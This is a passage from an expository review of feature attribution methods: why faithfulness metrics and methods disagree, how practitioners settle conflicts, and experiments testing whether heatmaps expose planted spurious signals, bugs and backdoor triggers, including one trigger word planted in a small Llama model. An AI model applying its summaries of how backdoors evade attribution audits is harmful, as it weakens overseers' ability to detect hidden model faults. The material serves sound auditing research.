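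The design of the test may partly explain that last finding. To score a patch, the heatmap method measures how replacing it changes the predicted water elsewhere, leaving out the patch itself. The deletion test measures all the water the network originally predicted, including in patches the test has already replaced. Turning a patch of water into background almost certainly removes the predicted water there, so a heatmap that ranks water first has an advantage. This difference in where the effect is measured could also explain why heatmaps based on the average background value did badly in some scenes, even though the test replaces water with the same value.

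A heatmap can also score well for the wrong reason. Heatmaps made by shuffling pixels did well on the deletion test in scenes with small or narrow bodies of water. But shuffling a patch that contains both water and land destroys the boundary between them, so the researchers suspect that these heatmaps show sensitivity to broken boundaries, and think their agreement with the deletion test may be coincidental.

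An obvious remedy is to use more realistic replacements. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* describes a reliability score by Stefan Bluecher and colleagues, which rates a replacement by how confident the model remains in the original class after part of the image is replaced. The idea is that artificial-looking replacements tend to destroy this confidence. But a replacement that reconstructs the missing object from its surroundings would also keep the model confident, because it restores the evidence the test was supposed to remove.

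### Does relativity support either view?

Someone who thinks that attribution methods answer different questions can say the same of the metrics, as Shanklin and colleagues argue in detail. They describe each metric by the altered inputs it uses, the response it counts in an explanation's favor, and the way it combines the results. Metrics could disagree because people have rival concepts of faithfulness, because they apply one concept to different claims, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason fits best. The word "excellent" can be sufficient for a prediction that doesn't depend on it, and the general demand for accuracy doesn't determine whether an explanation is about sufficiency or dependence.

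The purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice of method but may not settle it. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a refusal letter with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. This favors measuring the effect of correcting each factor alone. But if a penalty applies whenever at least one of two problems is present, fixing either alone changes nothing, so this measure would assign zero to both.

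Their argument has a gap at the point where the two views disagree most. They allow that some choices, including what replaces a removed feature, may be part of the claim in one setting and a source of measurement error in another. If two replacements are meant to represent the same absence, and one leads a network to detect water in random noise, that one gives a bad measurement.

Critics of the distinct-questions view can use the same results against it. If users should pick the method that fits their question, they need a way to check the fit, and they usually rely on faithfulness scores. But a developer who considers zero the natural replacement will probably choose both an attribution method and a deletion test that set features to zero. The score will then be high whether or not zero was the right choice. Each method scores best on its own kind of change, which would ordinarily support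 the distinct-questions view, but this is weak evidence where the definitions guarantee it.

The circularity also weakens the argument that disagreement comes from error. When a test uses a different replacement from the method's, a low score doesn't show that the method misdescribes the model, just as occlusion's failure under shifts of 0.5 doesn't. A low score is more informative when the test matches the method. Suppose SmoothGrad is tested on noise of the same width used to compute it, and it predicts the effect clearly worse than its competitors do. The choice of neighborhood can't explain the difference, so estimation error or a programming mistake becomes a likely cause. Matched tests are therefore better at exposing faulty methods than at showing that a method suits the user.

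A less circular check has to change the features in ways that match the question the user wants answered. If an applicant wonders whether another year in the job or another guarantor would help more, the test is to add one to each feature separately. The credit score stays at 5 with another year and rises to 6 with another guarantor, so the gradient's ranking is right and the ranking from removal to zero is wrong. If an auditor asks whether the model uses job tenure at all, the test is to vary tenure over its whole range, and the gradient's ranking fails. In both cases, the question determines the test before anyone computes an attribution, and either method can fail.

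The changes should also be realistic. To test whether a network relies on a hospital's tag, a researcher could compare X-rays of the same patients with and without the tag, which avoids inventing a replacement. Where such pairs don't exist, the evaluation should at least use several replacements, along with a random ranking and an attribution that ignores the model, such as an edge detector. If the edge detector scores highest, the metric can't show that any of the other heatmaps describe the network.

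## How often practitioners meet disagreement and how they settle it

Testing an attribution against changes that match the user's question takes time and requires a clear question. Studies suggest that few data scientists run such tests when attributions conflict. The main evidence comes from Krishna and colleagues, who interviewed data scientists, measured how much common methods disagree, and asked people to choose between conflicting attributions.

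### What data scientists count as disagreement

The half-hour interviews covered 25 people who worked for US technology or finance companies and used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreement between methods. These figures rely on the participants' memory. They also cover only regular users of attribution methods, so both shares could be much lower among all data scientists.

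Twenty-one participants considered the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the first five to ten. They saw a disagreement when two methods gave different sets. Nineteen paid attention to conflicting signs, 18 to the order of the top features, and 16 to the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. One participant recalled a loan denial in which one explanation showed a past bankruptcy contributing to the denial and another showed it weighing against the denial. This participant would have trusted the model's prediction after seeing the first explanation but not after the second.

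Of the 25 participants, 24 thought the sizes of the scores can't be compared across methods, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides the output among the features. Yet participants expected the methods to agree on which features matter most and in what order. That expectation is mistaken if the methods measure different quantities.

### How much the methods disagree

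Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. They used four datasets, which covered 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs, and the results varied widely.

| Data | Methods | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, split into regions | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation | 0.90 |
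| Photographs, single pixels | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 |
| News articles, words | Gradient and Gradient × Input | Feature agreement, top 11 | 0.61 |
| News articles, words | Most pairs | Rank agreement, top 11 | Below 0.1 |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the first two rows may come from the size of the image features. But the rows also compare different methods. LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, whereas SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients measure different quantities. It is therefore unclear from the two figures how much of the gap comes from using regions instead of pixels.

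On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs strongly disagreed. Han and colleagues derived the same groups from the methods' definitions. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, so estimation error probably explains little of the disagreement.

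They found that the methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, and they suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly. Complexity may add to the disagreement, but the methods also disagreed on logistic regression, whose weights can be read directly. Even for that model, correct slopes and correct contributions can rank the features differently.

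The number of features had a less consistent effect. Disagreement was stronger for the loan data, which had 20 features, than for the defendant data, which had seven. But when Krishna and colleagues added larger datasets, including one with 128 features, disagreement didn't change drastically overall. On that largest dataset, though, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed substantially less with the other methods.

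### Why agreement doesn't measure quality

Some researchers have used agreement to judge attribution methods. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a text classifier's predictions, because the weights correlate weakly with other attributions. Later researchers modified the attention mechanism and presented a higher correlation as a sign of greater faithfulness.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether this practice makes sense in *Order in the Court*. They applied LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two variants of SHAP to two kinds of text classifier, a BiLSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions) and DistilBERT (a small transformer). They explained the classifiers' predictions on 500 texts from each of five datasets and compared the word rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of word pairs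 in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

The average tau was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. If agreement measures quality, then at most one of the methods comes close to explaining DistilBERT correctly.

Neely and colleagues reject this conclusion. They argue that no method has been established as a standard for judging the others, and that several rankings may be equally faithful because any ranking captures only a small part of what a model does. In a movie review, a few strongly positive or negative words may reveal the verdict, but it is unclear how to rank the other words.

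A low tau can therefore hide agreement about the words that matter. Suppose two methods rank the same two words first and second in a 20-word review, and each orders the other 18 at random. Of the 190 word pairs, 37 include at least one of the top words, and both methods order these pairs the same way. They agree on about half of the other 153 pairs, which therefore add nothing to tau on average. The expected tau is 37/190, or about 0.19.

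This argument doesn't apply to every conflict. The two variants of SHAP, one built on Integrated Gradients and the other on DeepLIFT, both approximate Shapley values, yet their average tau was only 0.28. Neely and colleagues write that this doesn't mean the methods are wrong, only that users can't treat them as interchangeable. But two approximations of the same values can't both be accurate if they differ substantially. Differences in how the variants rank unimportant words may account for some of the gap, but any remaining disagreement is error in at least one of them.

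Agreement between two methods also depends heavily on the model. On short movie-review sentences, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. A data scientist who finds that the two methods agree closely on one model therefore can't assume they will on another.

Neely and colleagues at first recommended diagnostic tests of each method's properties instead of agreement between methods. A year later, in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) advised trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task. This check measures how plausible the explanations are to people rather than how faithful they are to the model.

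### Choosing between two attributions

Many people already rely on intuition when attribution methods disagree. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to compare five pairs of attributions each. The attributions explained a neural network that predicts the risk scores given to defendants by COMPAS, a commercial tool used by judges. Participants saw bar charts of the attribution scores for all seven features and a one-line description of each method. The researchers told them to assume that the network had correctly predicted a high risk.

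In 68% of responses, participants said that the two attributions mostly or completely disagreed. It is unclear how typical these pairs of attributions were. Krishna and colleagues write in the main text that they selected examples with various levels of agreement, but they write in an appendix that they selected the prediction with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods. If the appendix is right, participants saw some of the mildest disagreements available.

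Participants who noticed a disagreement then chose the explanation they would rely on or answered "it depends". They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but Gradient × Input in only 7.0% of those that involved it. They gave three main kinds of reasons.

In 33% of cases, participants thought one method was inherently better because of its theory, its stability or its publication date. Some of these reasons have merit, such as one participant's doubt that the gradient holds anywhere except very close to the input. But a recent publication date is no evidence that a method describes the network being explained correctly.

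In 32% of cases, participants chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. This is risky when the aim is to find out whether a model behaves badly. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input assigned importance only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. Someone who dismissed the attribution as implausible would have missed a possible warning.

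The third reason, at 23%, was that LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for tabular data. Han and colleagues also base their advice on the type of data, but they recommend against both methods for continuous features, such as age and length of stay in jail in the defendants' data. Practitioners seem to follow the custom more from familiarity than from analysis. Of the reasons given for choosing KernelSHAP, 36% were that it suits tabular data, 25% that it was familiar, and only 14% that it is a better algorithm overall.

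The study asked participants which explanation they would rely on without telling them what they would use it for. This limits what it can show about the dispute between the two views, because participants had little basis for matching a method to a question. One person who answered "it depends" said the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with some baseline or an understanding of the model's immediate local behavior. Others who gave this answer wanted more information, would have asked an expert, or didn't know.

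People often quote another result from this study, that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary heuristics or don't know how to resolve disagreements. This figure is about their daily work, not the choices between bar charts, and it comes from only the 14 people who had encountered disagreement. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods at work, and 19 of them answered the question about disagreement. Three of the five who didn't report encountering it said they hadn't really paid attention to it.

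Seven of the 14 had personal rules, such as picking a favorite method or one with well-documented software. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two turned to other metrics, such as faithfulness. The 86% is therefore the 12 of 14 who relied on personal rules or had no way to resolve the conflict. Even if the 14 were a random sample of practitioners, the 95% confidence interval would run from 57% to 98%.

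Educators made similar choices in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025). They compared LIME, SHAP and a third explanation, labeled the confounder, for predictions about students in several courses. In one course, 80% trusted SHAP most. In another, nobody trusted LIME most, but in a third, 81.8% did. These percentages are consistent with groups of only ten or eleven people, so the exact values mean little. The educators had different ideas about why students succeed or fail, and they tended to trust explanations that matched those ideas. An expert may therefore learn nothing from an attribution that contradicts their beliefs, because they can usually find another method whose attribution agrees with them.

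### Misreading a single attribution

To choose a method by the question it answers, practitioners need to know what its scores mean. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists as they examined a model that predicts income, then surveyed 197 more. Each of the 11 used either SHAP or a tool for generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature that people can inspect directly.

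Although the researchers provided tutorials, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants also leaned toward deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it or the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsensical ones. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to do so. Since each of the 11 participants used only one tool, conflicting attributions can't have caused the confusion. A second attribution that disagrees might even help such users notice that the first needs interpretation.

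In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants usually understood which features an attribution ranked highest. But four of them also took the sign and size of a feature's score as evidence of whether to increase or decrease that feature, which the score alone can't show.

Suppose a linear credit model rewards income and penalizes debt, and an applicant has below-average income and above-average debt. Both features have negative marginal Shapley values because both pull the applicant's score below the average. To improve the score, the applicant would need to raise income and lower debt. The attribution is accurate, but an applicant who read a minus sign as advice to reduce the feature would wrongly try to lower their income.

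The same study found the opposite mistake with ICE plots, which show how one prediction changes as a single feature varies. These plots do show the direction of the change, but all participants tried to infer the ranking of features from the slopes or shapes of the curves, as if the plot were an attribution. Participants tried to answer several questions with whichever explanation they had, and made assumptions where it didn't give them the answer.

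People's trust in an explanation does not show that they have understood it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations of biased models. These included CP profiles, which, like ICE plots, show how a prediction varies with one feature, and Anchors, which gives a rule that is nearly sufficient for the prediction.

| Display | Comprehension | Trust |
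|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| CP profiles | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 53.9 |

People placed the most trust in the two displays they understood least. A plausible reason, based on the statistical analysis, is that people who understood more perceived more bias, and those who perceived more bias trusted less. If so, low trust was a reasonable response to an unfair model. A user who settles a conflict by choosing the explanation that inspires more confidence may therefore choose the less informative one.

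### Bad practice or unusable advice

Someone who thinks that the methods answer different questions can blame these results on poor practice. *Gamut*, a study built around an interactive tool for inspecting models, found that data scientists do interpret models for different reasons and tailor explanations to particular audiences. On this account, they lack knowledge of which method suits which purpose. The remedy would be training, or software that corrects misreadings as they occur, as *Explanation Navigator* aims to do through conversational guidance. Krishna and colleagues also call for regular education of practitioners.

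Critics can reply that the advice to match method and question is too demanding. Kaur and colleagues' participants were data scientists who had a tutorial, and most still couldn't describe their charts. Loan applicants and judges will usually know less. Sarpong and Commey add that users rarely see the mathematical choices that cause disagreement, such as the baseline, so even a careful user may not know what question a chart answers. If hardly anyone can follow the advice, it offers little protection against misleading attributions, however sound it is in theory.

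The existing studies can't settle this because none of them gave people a fair chance to follow the advice. A suitable experiment would give participants a definite question with a known answer, explain plainly what each method measures, and record whether they pick a method that leads to the right answer. Krishna and colleagues supplied brief descriptions but no question. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) comes closer in one respect, since it varies how correct the attributions are and asks people to predict the model's output. But it tests the effect of incorrect attributions rather than whether people can choose between methods.

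KernelSHAP's popularity cannot show that it was right, either. Krishna and colleagues warn that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations, but their results would look the same if every bar chart had answered some question exactly.

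## Experiments on finding spurious correlations, backdoors and bugs

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by choosing the downstream question before computing any attributions. They plant a fault in a model and check whether attributions reveal it, and some also ask people to judge the model. If methods answer different questions, at least one should reveal each fault, and supporters of that view should be able to predict which one. If methods recommended for debugging miss the fault, or point to it in models that don't have it, that supports the error view.

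The planted faults include spurious correlations, programming mistakes and backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that makes a model give a certain output whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a smiley face. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and use image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

### Four planted bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods on four bugs.

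| Bug | How the researchers planted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | They put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Mislabeled examples | They flipped 10% of the training labels | Heatmaps looked much the same with right and wrong labels |
| Lost weights | They reset the layers of a trained network, starting at the output | Guided backpropagation and similar methods hardly responded to the later layers |
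| Unfamiliar inputs | They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Heatmaps often looked normal, but for most methods the ranking of pixels was unrelated to the normal one |

The network with the background bug correctly classified 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, so it had learned to use the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with a mask covering the whole background, using the similarity measure SSIM. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two were VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under noise, and a squared version of SmoothGrad, and both scored below 0.08.

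In a second comparison, the researchers weighted the mask by the method's own heatmap for the background without the animal. Every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. But this largely compares a method with itself, so a method that returned almost the same heatmap for every picture would also score well. The scores support the claim that most methods reveal a spurious background, but they are unreliable for ranking the methods.

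For mislabeled examples, the SSIM between heatmaps from networks trained with the right and the wrong label was between 0.73 and 0.99. This similarity isn't necessarily an error, because a network may rely on the same pixels whether a dog was labeled a dog or a bird, and no attribution method is defined to show whether a label is right. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, looked more promising. In a small trial, a user would have had to check 11% of the training set on average to find a mislabeled example.

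### What people relied on when judging models

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% of them had some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

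Participants firmly rejected a network with a random last layer, a network trained on random labels, and a normal network that had to classify unfamiliar breeds. All three networks predicted the wrong breeds, and participants mostly gave this as their reason. They rarely mentioned the heatmaps.

They were less certain about a network that had learned to associate each breed with a particular background. It was tested on pictures with the same backgrounds, so its predictions were presumably mostly right and the heatmaps had to reveal the fault. The average ratings depended heavily on the method:

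| Heatmap shown | Normal network | Network relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People rated the faulty network 1.8 points lower than the normal one when shown SmoothGrad heatmaps, but slightly higher when shown Integrated Gradients heatmaps. An auditor's choice of method could therefore decide whether a company sells the faulty network. However, no group in the study judged the networks without heatmaps, so it is unclear how much even SmoothGrad helped. The pictures alone, which showed dogs pasted onto odd backgrounds, may have made some participants suspicious.

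### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Auditors often don't know where to look for a bug, unlike researchers who have planted one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes between confirming that a model relies on a suspected signal and discovering a signal that nobody suspected. In its example, an engineer who knows nothing about a hospital tag on knee X-rays receives a network that uses the tag to detect arthritis.

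The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The networks estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognized dog breeds. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of those images switched to the class with the signal. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

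They then used SSIM to compare heatmaps in several ways. These are some of the results for the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's heatmap and the location of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's heatmap and the location of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks' heatmaps, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
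| Spurious network's heatmap and the location of the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the network ignored it (second row). For dog breeds, the gradient's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Part of this similarity may come from large areas that are dark in both images. Even so, an auditor who sees a highlighted tag should rerun the network without it before concluding that the network uses the tag.

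The third row simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no warning in this situation. This makes sense for guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps were similar for both networks. The other three methods' heatmaps differed between the networks, with similarities below 0.4, which the researchers consider weak. But the engineer has only one network and can't make this comparison. Heatmaps from two normal networks that start training from different random weights might also differ just as much.

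A small example shows why it is so hard to discover a signal in images that don't contain it. Suppose part of a network detects a tag made of three pixels by computing

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2)

where each pixel is 0 if dark and 1 if bright. The result is 1 when all three pixels are bright and 0 otherwise. On an image with the tag, the gradient is 1 for every pixel, and darkening any of them lowers the result by 1. On an image without the tag, where all three pixels are dark, the gradient is 0 and brightening any one pixel changes nothing. Both attributions are correct, but the image without the tag offers no hint that the network would respond to one.

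Based on these experiments, a user who wants to confirm a suspicion with attributions needs images that contain the suspected signal and has to explain the class that the signal predicts. For example, if the tag indicates that a child hasn't reached puberty, the user should explain the score for that age group, even if the network predicts a different one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. However, it also compares explanations from networks with and without the correlation. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but an auditor rarely has a copy of the network without the correlation.

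### A blinded test with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether knowing about possible spurious signals helps people. They randomly assigned 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to receive a warning about such signals or no warning. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly the prediction of a class responds to a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the user defines with example images.

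| Shown to participants | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers are median ratings. Only the group that saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the spurious network, and only when warned. This fits the distinction between confirming and discovering, because TCAV can test a signal only if someone has already thought of it.

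The results for SmoothGrad are somewhat better than the paper's summary suggests. People who used it rated the spurious network one point lower than the normal one, and one point lower than people who saw only predictions rated it. But their rating of 3 means "undecided", and warning people did not change it. So although SmoothGrad highlighted the right region in an automated comparison, that was not enough to make people reject the network.

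Such failures don't prove that the heatmaps were wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) asked people to find mistakes made by linear models that predict house prices. Adebayo and colleagues report that people found this difficult even when they could see the models' coefficients, which describe a linear model exactly.

### Detecting abnormal networks

An auditor may first want to know whether a network is abnormal at all. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, compared 24 abnormal networks with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting point. For a network f and an image x, they computed

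anomaly score = (average distance from f's heatmap to the 12 normal heatmaps) / (average distance among the normal heatmaps)

This takes into account how much normal networks differ from one another. The distance came from software whose ratings roughly match people's sense of how similar two images look. No people took part. A method counted as detecting a network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary test images was higher than that of every normal network.

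| Type of abnormal network | Number | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy, stylized or adversarial images | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious class number in the corner | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on images with blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

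Unlike attributions, caricatures are synthetic images that exaggerate what a layer of the network detects in a picture. Guided Grad-CAM, the fifth method in the study, detected the same number of networks as Grad-CAM in every row.

The high counts in the first row are of limited use because most of these networks were visibly less accurate, so an ordinary test would have exposed them. The faults in the other rows had little effect on accuracy in most cases. Integrated Gradients detected all four networks with the spurious class number, even though the researchers hadn't added the number to the test images. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an attribution method can give some warning of an unsuspected signal. But the warning doesn't show what is wrong, and getting it requires a dozen normal networks for comparison.

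Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the anomaly score could pick out the images on which a network behaves abnormally, such as those with a backdoor's trigger. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen affected image scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 50% is chance. On the six backdoors, all four attribution methods scored between 94% and 100%. Integrated Gradients, for example, had detected only one backdoor on ordinary images but did almost perfectly once images with the trigger were available, which again shows the gap between discovering a problem and confirming it. On networks with a missing class, Integrated Gradients scored between 46% and 61%, close to chance.

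The good results on backdoors may not extend to better-hidden ones. Denain and Steinhardt note that most of the seven attribution methods in a 2020 study by Lin and colleagues, which used more sophisticated triggers, failed to locate the trigger.

### Finding trojans by attribution or synthesis

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, a common image network. Four used a small patch as the trigger, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image a bullfrog. Four used a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans, and four used an object that naturally appeared in the picture, such as a fork.

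They tested 16 attribution methods on the patch trojans only, using 100 images that contained a trigger. They measured success by the correlation between the heatmap and a mask of the patch's location, and used an edge detector as a baseline. Ten of the 16 methods did no better than the edge detector on average. The gradient, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two methods that alter features one at a time did modestly better. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector.

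These results also depend on the measure. Denain and Steinhardt say an earlier version of the comparison showed that most methods could approximately locate the trigger but could not beat a simple baseline. That version measured the average difference between heatmap and mask, and its baseline was a blank heatmap. The patch covers only 8% of the image, so a blank heatmap is wrong on 8% of the pixels. A heatmap that clearly marks the patch but adds faint noise everywhere else can have a larger average error, even though it would be far more useful to a person. Losing to a blank heatmap is therefore weak evidence against a method, and losing to an edge detector on correlation is stronger evidence.

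Casper and colleagues then tested nine feature synthesis methods, which generate or assemble images that push the network toward a chosen output. They need no images that contain the trigger. One thousand people took part, 100 for each method and 100 who saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, they looked at the synthetic images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked in general for style trojans. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

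Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods "do more with less" than attribution. It is hard to verify that synthesis methods do more, because the two experiments used different measures and nobody tried to identify a trojan from heatmaps. But they have the clear advantage of needing no triggered images, whereas an attribution can highlight a smiley face only after someone has supplied a picture with one. The synthesis experiment also gave help that an auditor wouldn't have, since the correct trigger was always among the eight options.

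The researchers caution that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding a natural fault. They also caution that occlusion's success with patches may not generalize, because occlusion is known to work poorly on very small or large features and on sets of features.

### Faults that attributions have uncovered

Attributions have also revealed faults that researchers did not plant. The best-known cases are named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. Machine learning researchers use the name for models that rely on unintended cues (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heatmaps to show that image classifiers relied on source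 tags, the small captions that credit a photograph's origin. Because the tags were visible in the images, attributions could point to them without anyone suspecting them first.

Attributions can also help people understand a model's behavior, but a method that helps in one setting may not help in another. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much each method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Giang Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found attributions no more effective than showing people similar training images.

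Stephen Casper thinks engineering successes are rare, and he and his colleagues write that interpretability tools have identified comparatively few previously unknown bugs. They also argue that attribution has no clear advantage over studying how a model handles its test data, since both are limited to features in the data a user already has. In 2023, Casper named one exception in which attributions had taught people something new about a model. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues (2022) used attributions to show people which words influenced a language classifier, which helped them rewrite texts until the classifier made a mistake. The process took a lot of human effort and explored only small variations on existing texts.

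The source tags are arguably another exception. Casper's comparison with test data is still a fair challenge, because a method that takes time to interpret should find faults that looking at the model's mistakes would miss. Attributions are most likely to do this when the test data also contains the spurious signal. The model then stays accurate and may make few mistakes, but a heatmap can still highlight the signal.

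### Whether matching the method to the fault helped

The experiments show that success depends on both the method and the fault. Integrated Gradients detected all the networks with a spurious class number but only one of six with a backdoor, while caricatures did the reverse. None of the experiments tested whether people detect more faults if they choose the method that suits the question. Nobody assigned a method to each fault beforehand and compared its results with another method's.

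This pattern fits the distinct-questions view but supports it only weakly, because nobody has explained why the question Integrated Gradients answers should concern class numbers more than backdoors. Occlusion's success with patch trojans is easier to explain, because covering a region and watching the output is close to testing whether a patch there caused the prediction. A supporter of the distinct-questions view could have predicted this success, but apparently nobody did.

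*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) comes closer to testing whether a user can choose a better method in advance. It trained a model with a known spurious correlation and scored attribution methods with a new type of faithfulness metric. A variant of Integrated Gradients scored better than the original, and its heatmaps also matched the spurious signal better. The metric therefore helped select a method for debugging, but it did so by overall score rather than by whether the method's definition fit the question.

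The evidence on text is also mixed. Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in text classifiers and found, as Adebayo and colleagues report, that a method's effectiveness depends on the task and the type of shortcut. In 2025, Lee and colleagues planted a trigger word in a small Llama language model. They knew the trigger and put it in the prompts, so they tested whether attribution could confirm a known trigger, not whether it could find an unknown one.

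The blurred background is the hardest case for the advice to match the method to the question. All four attribution methods did poorly on it, even though the researchers knew what to look for. Pixel scores may be the wrong kind of answer here, because even a perfect heatmap could show only that the background mattered, not that its blurriness did. An auditor who suspects blur can test for it without attribution by sharpening or blurring the background and running the network again.

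## Averaging methods and other ways to produce agreement

When attribution methods conflict, a user can pick one, but researchers have also looked for ways to remove the conflict. Some merge the scores into a single list. Others change the model, the set of inputs being compared, or the features that receive scores. The resulting agreement is useful only if the user learns more about the model from it than from the conflicting scores.

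### When averaging reduces error

Averaging works well when the scores are estimates of the same quantity. Suppose two runs of KernelSHAP draw different random samples, and each run's score for a feature is correct on average, with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the mean of the two scores has variance

(σ² + σ²)/4 = σ²/2

so averaging halves the variance. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, and averaging achieves nothing when ρ = 1.

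Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the averaged attributions share. In the credit example, f = 4·min(x₁, 1) + x₂ at (2, 1), every run of Integrated Gradients with the same five points attributes 3.2 to the job instead of 4, so the mean is also 3.2.

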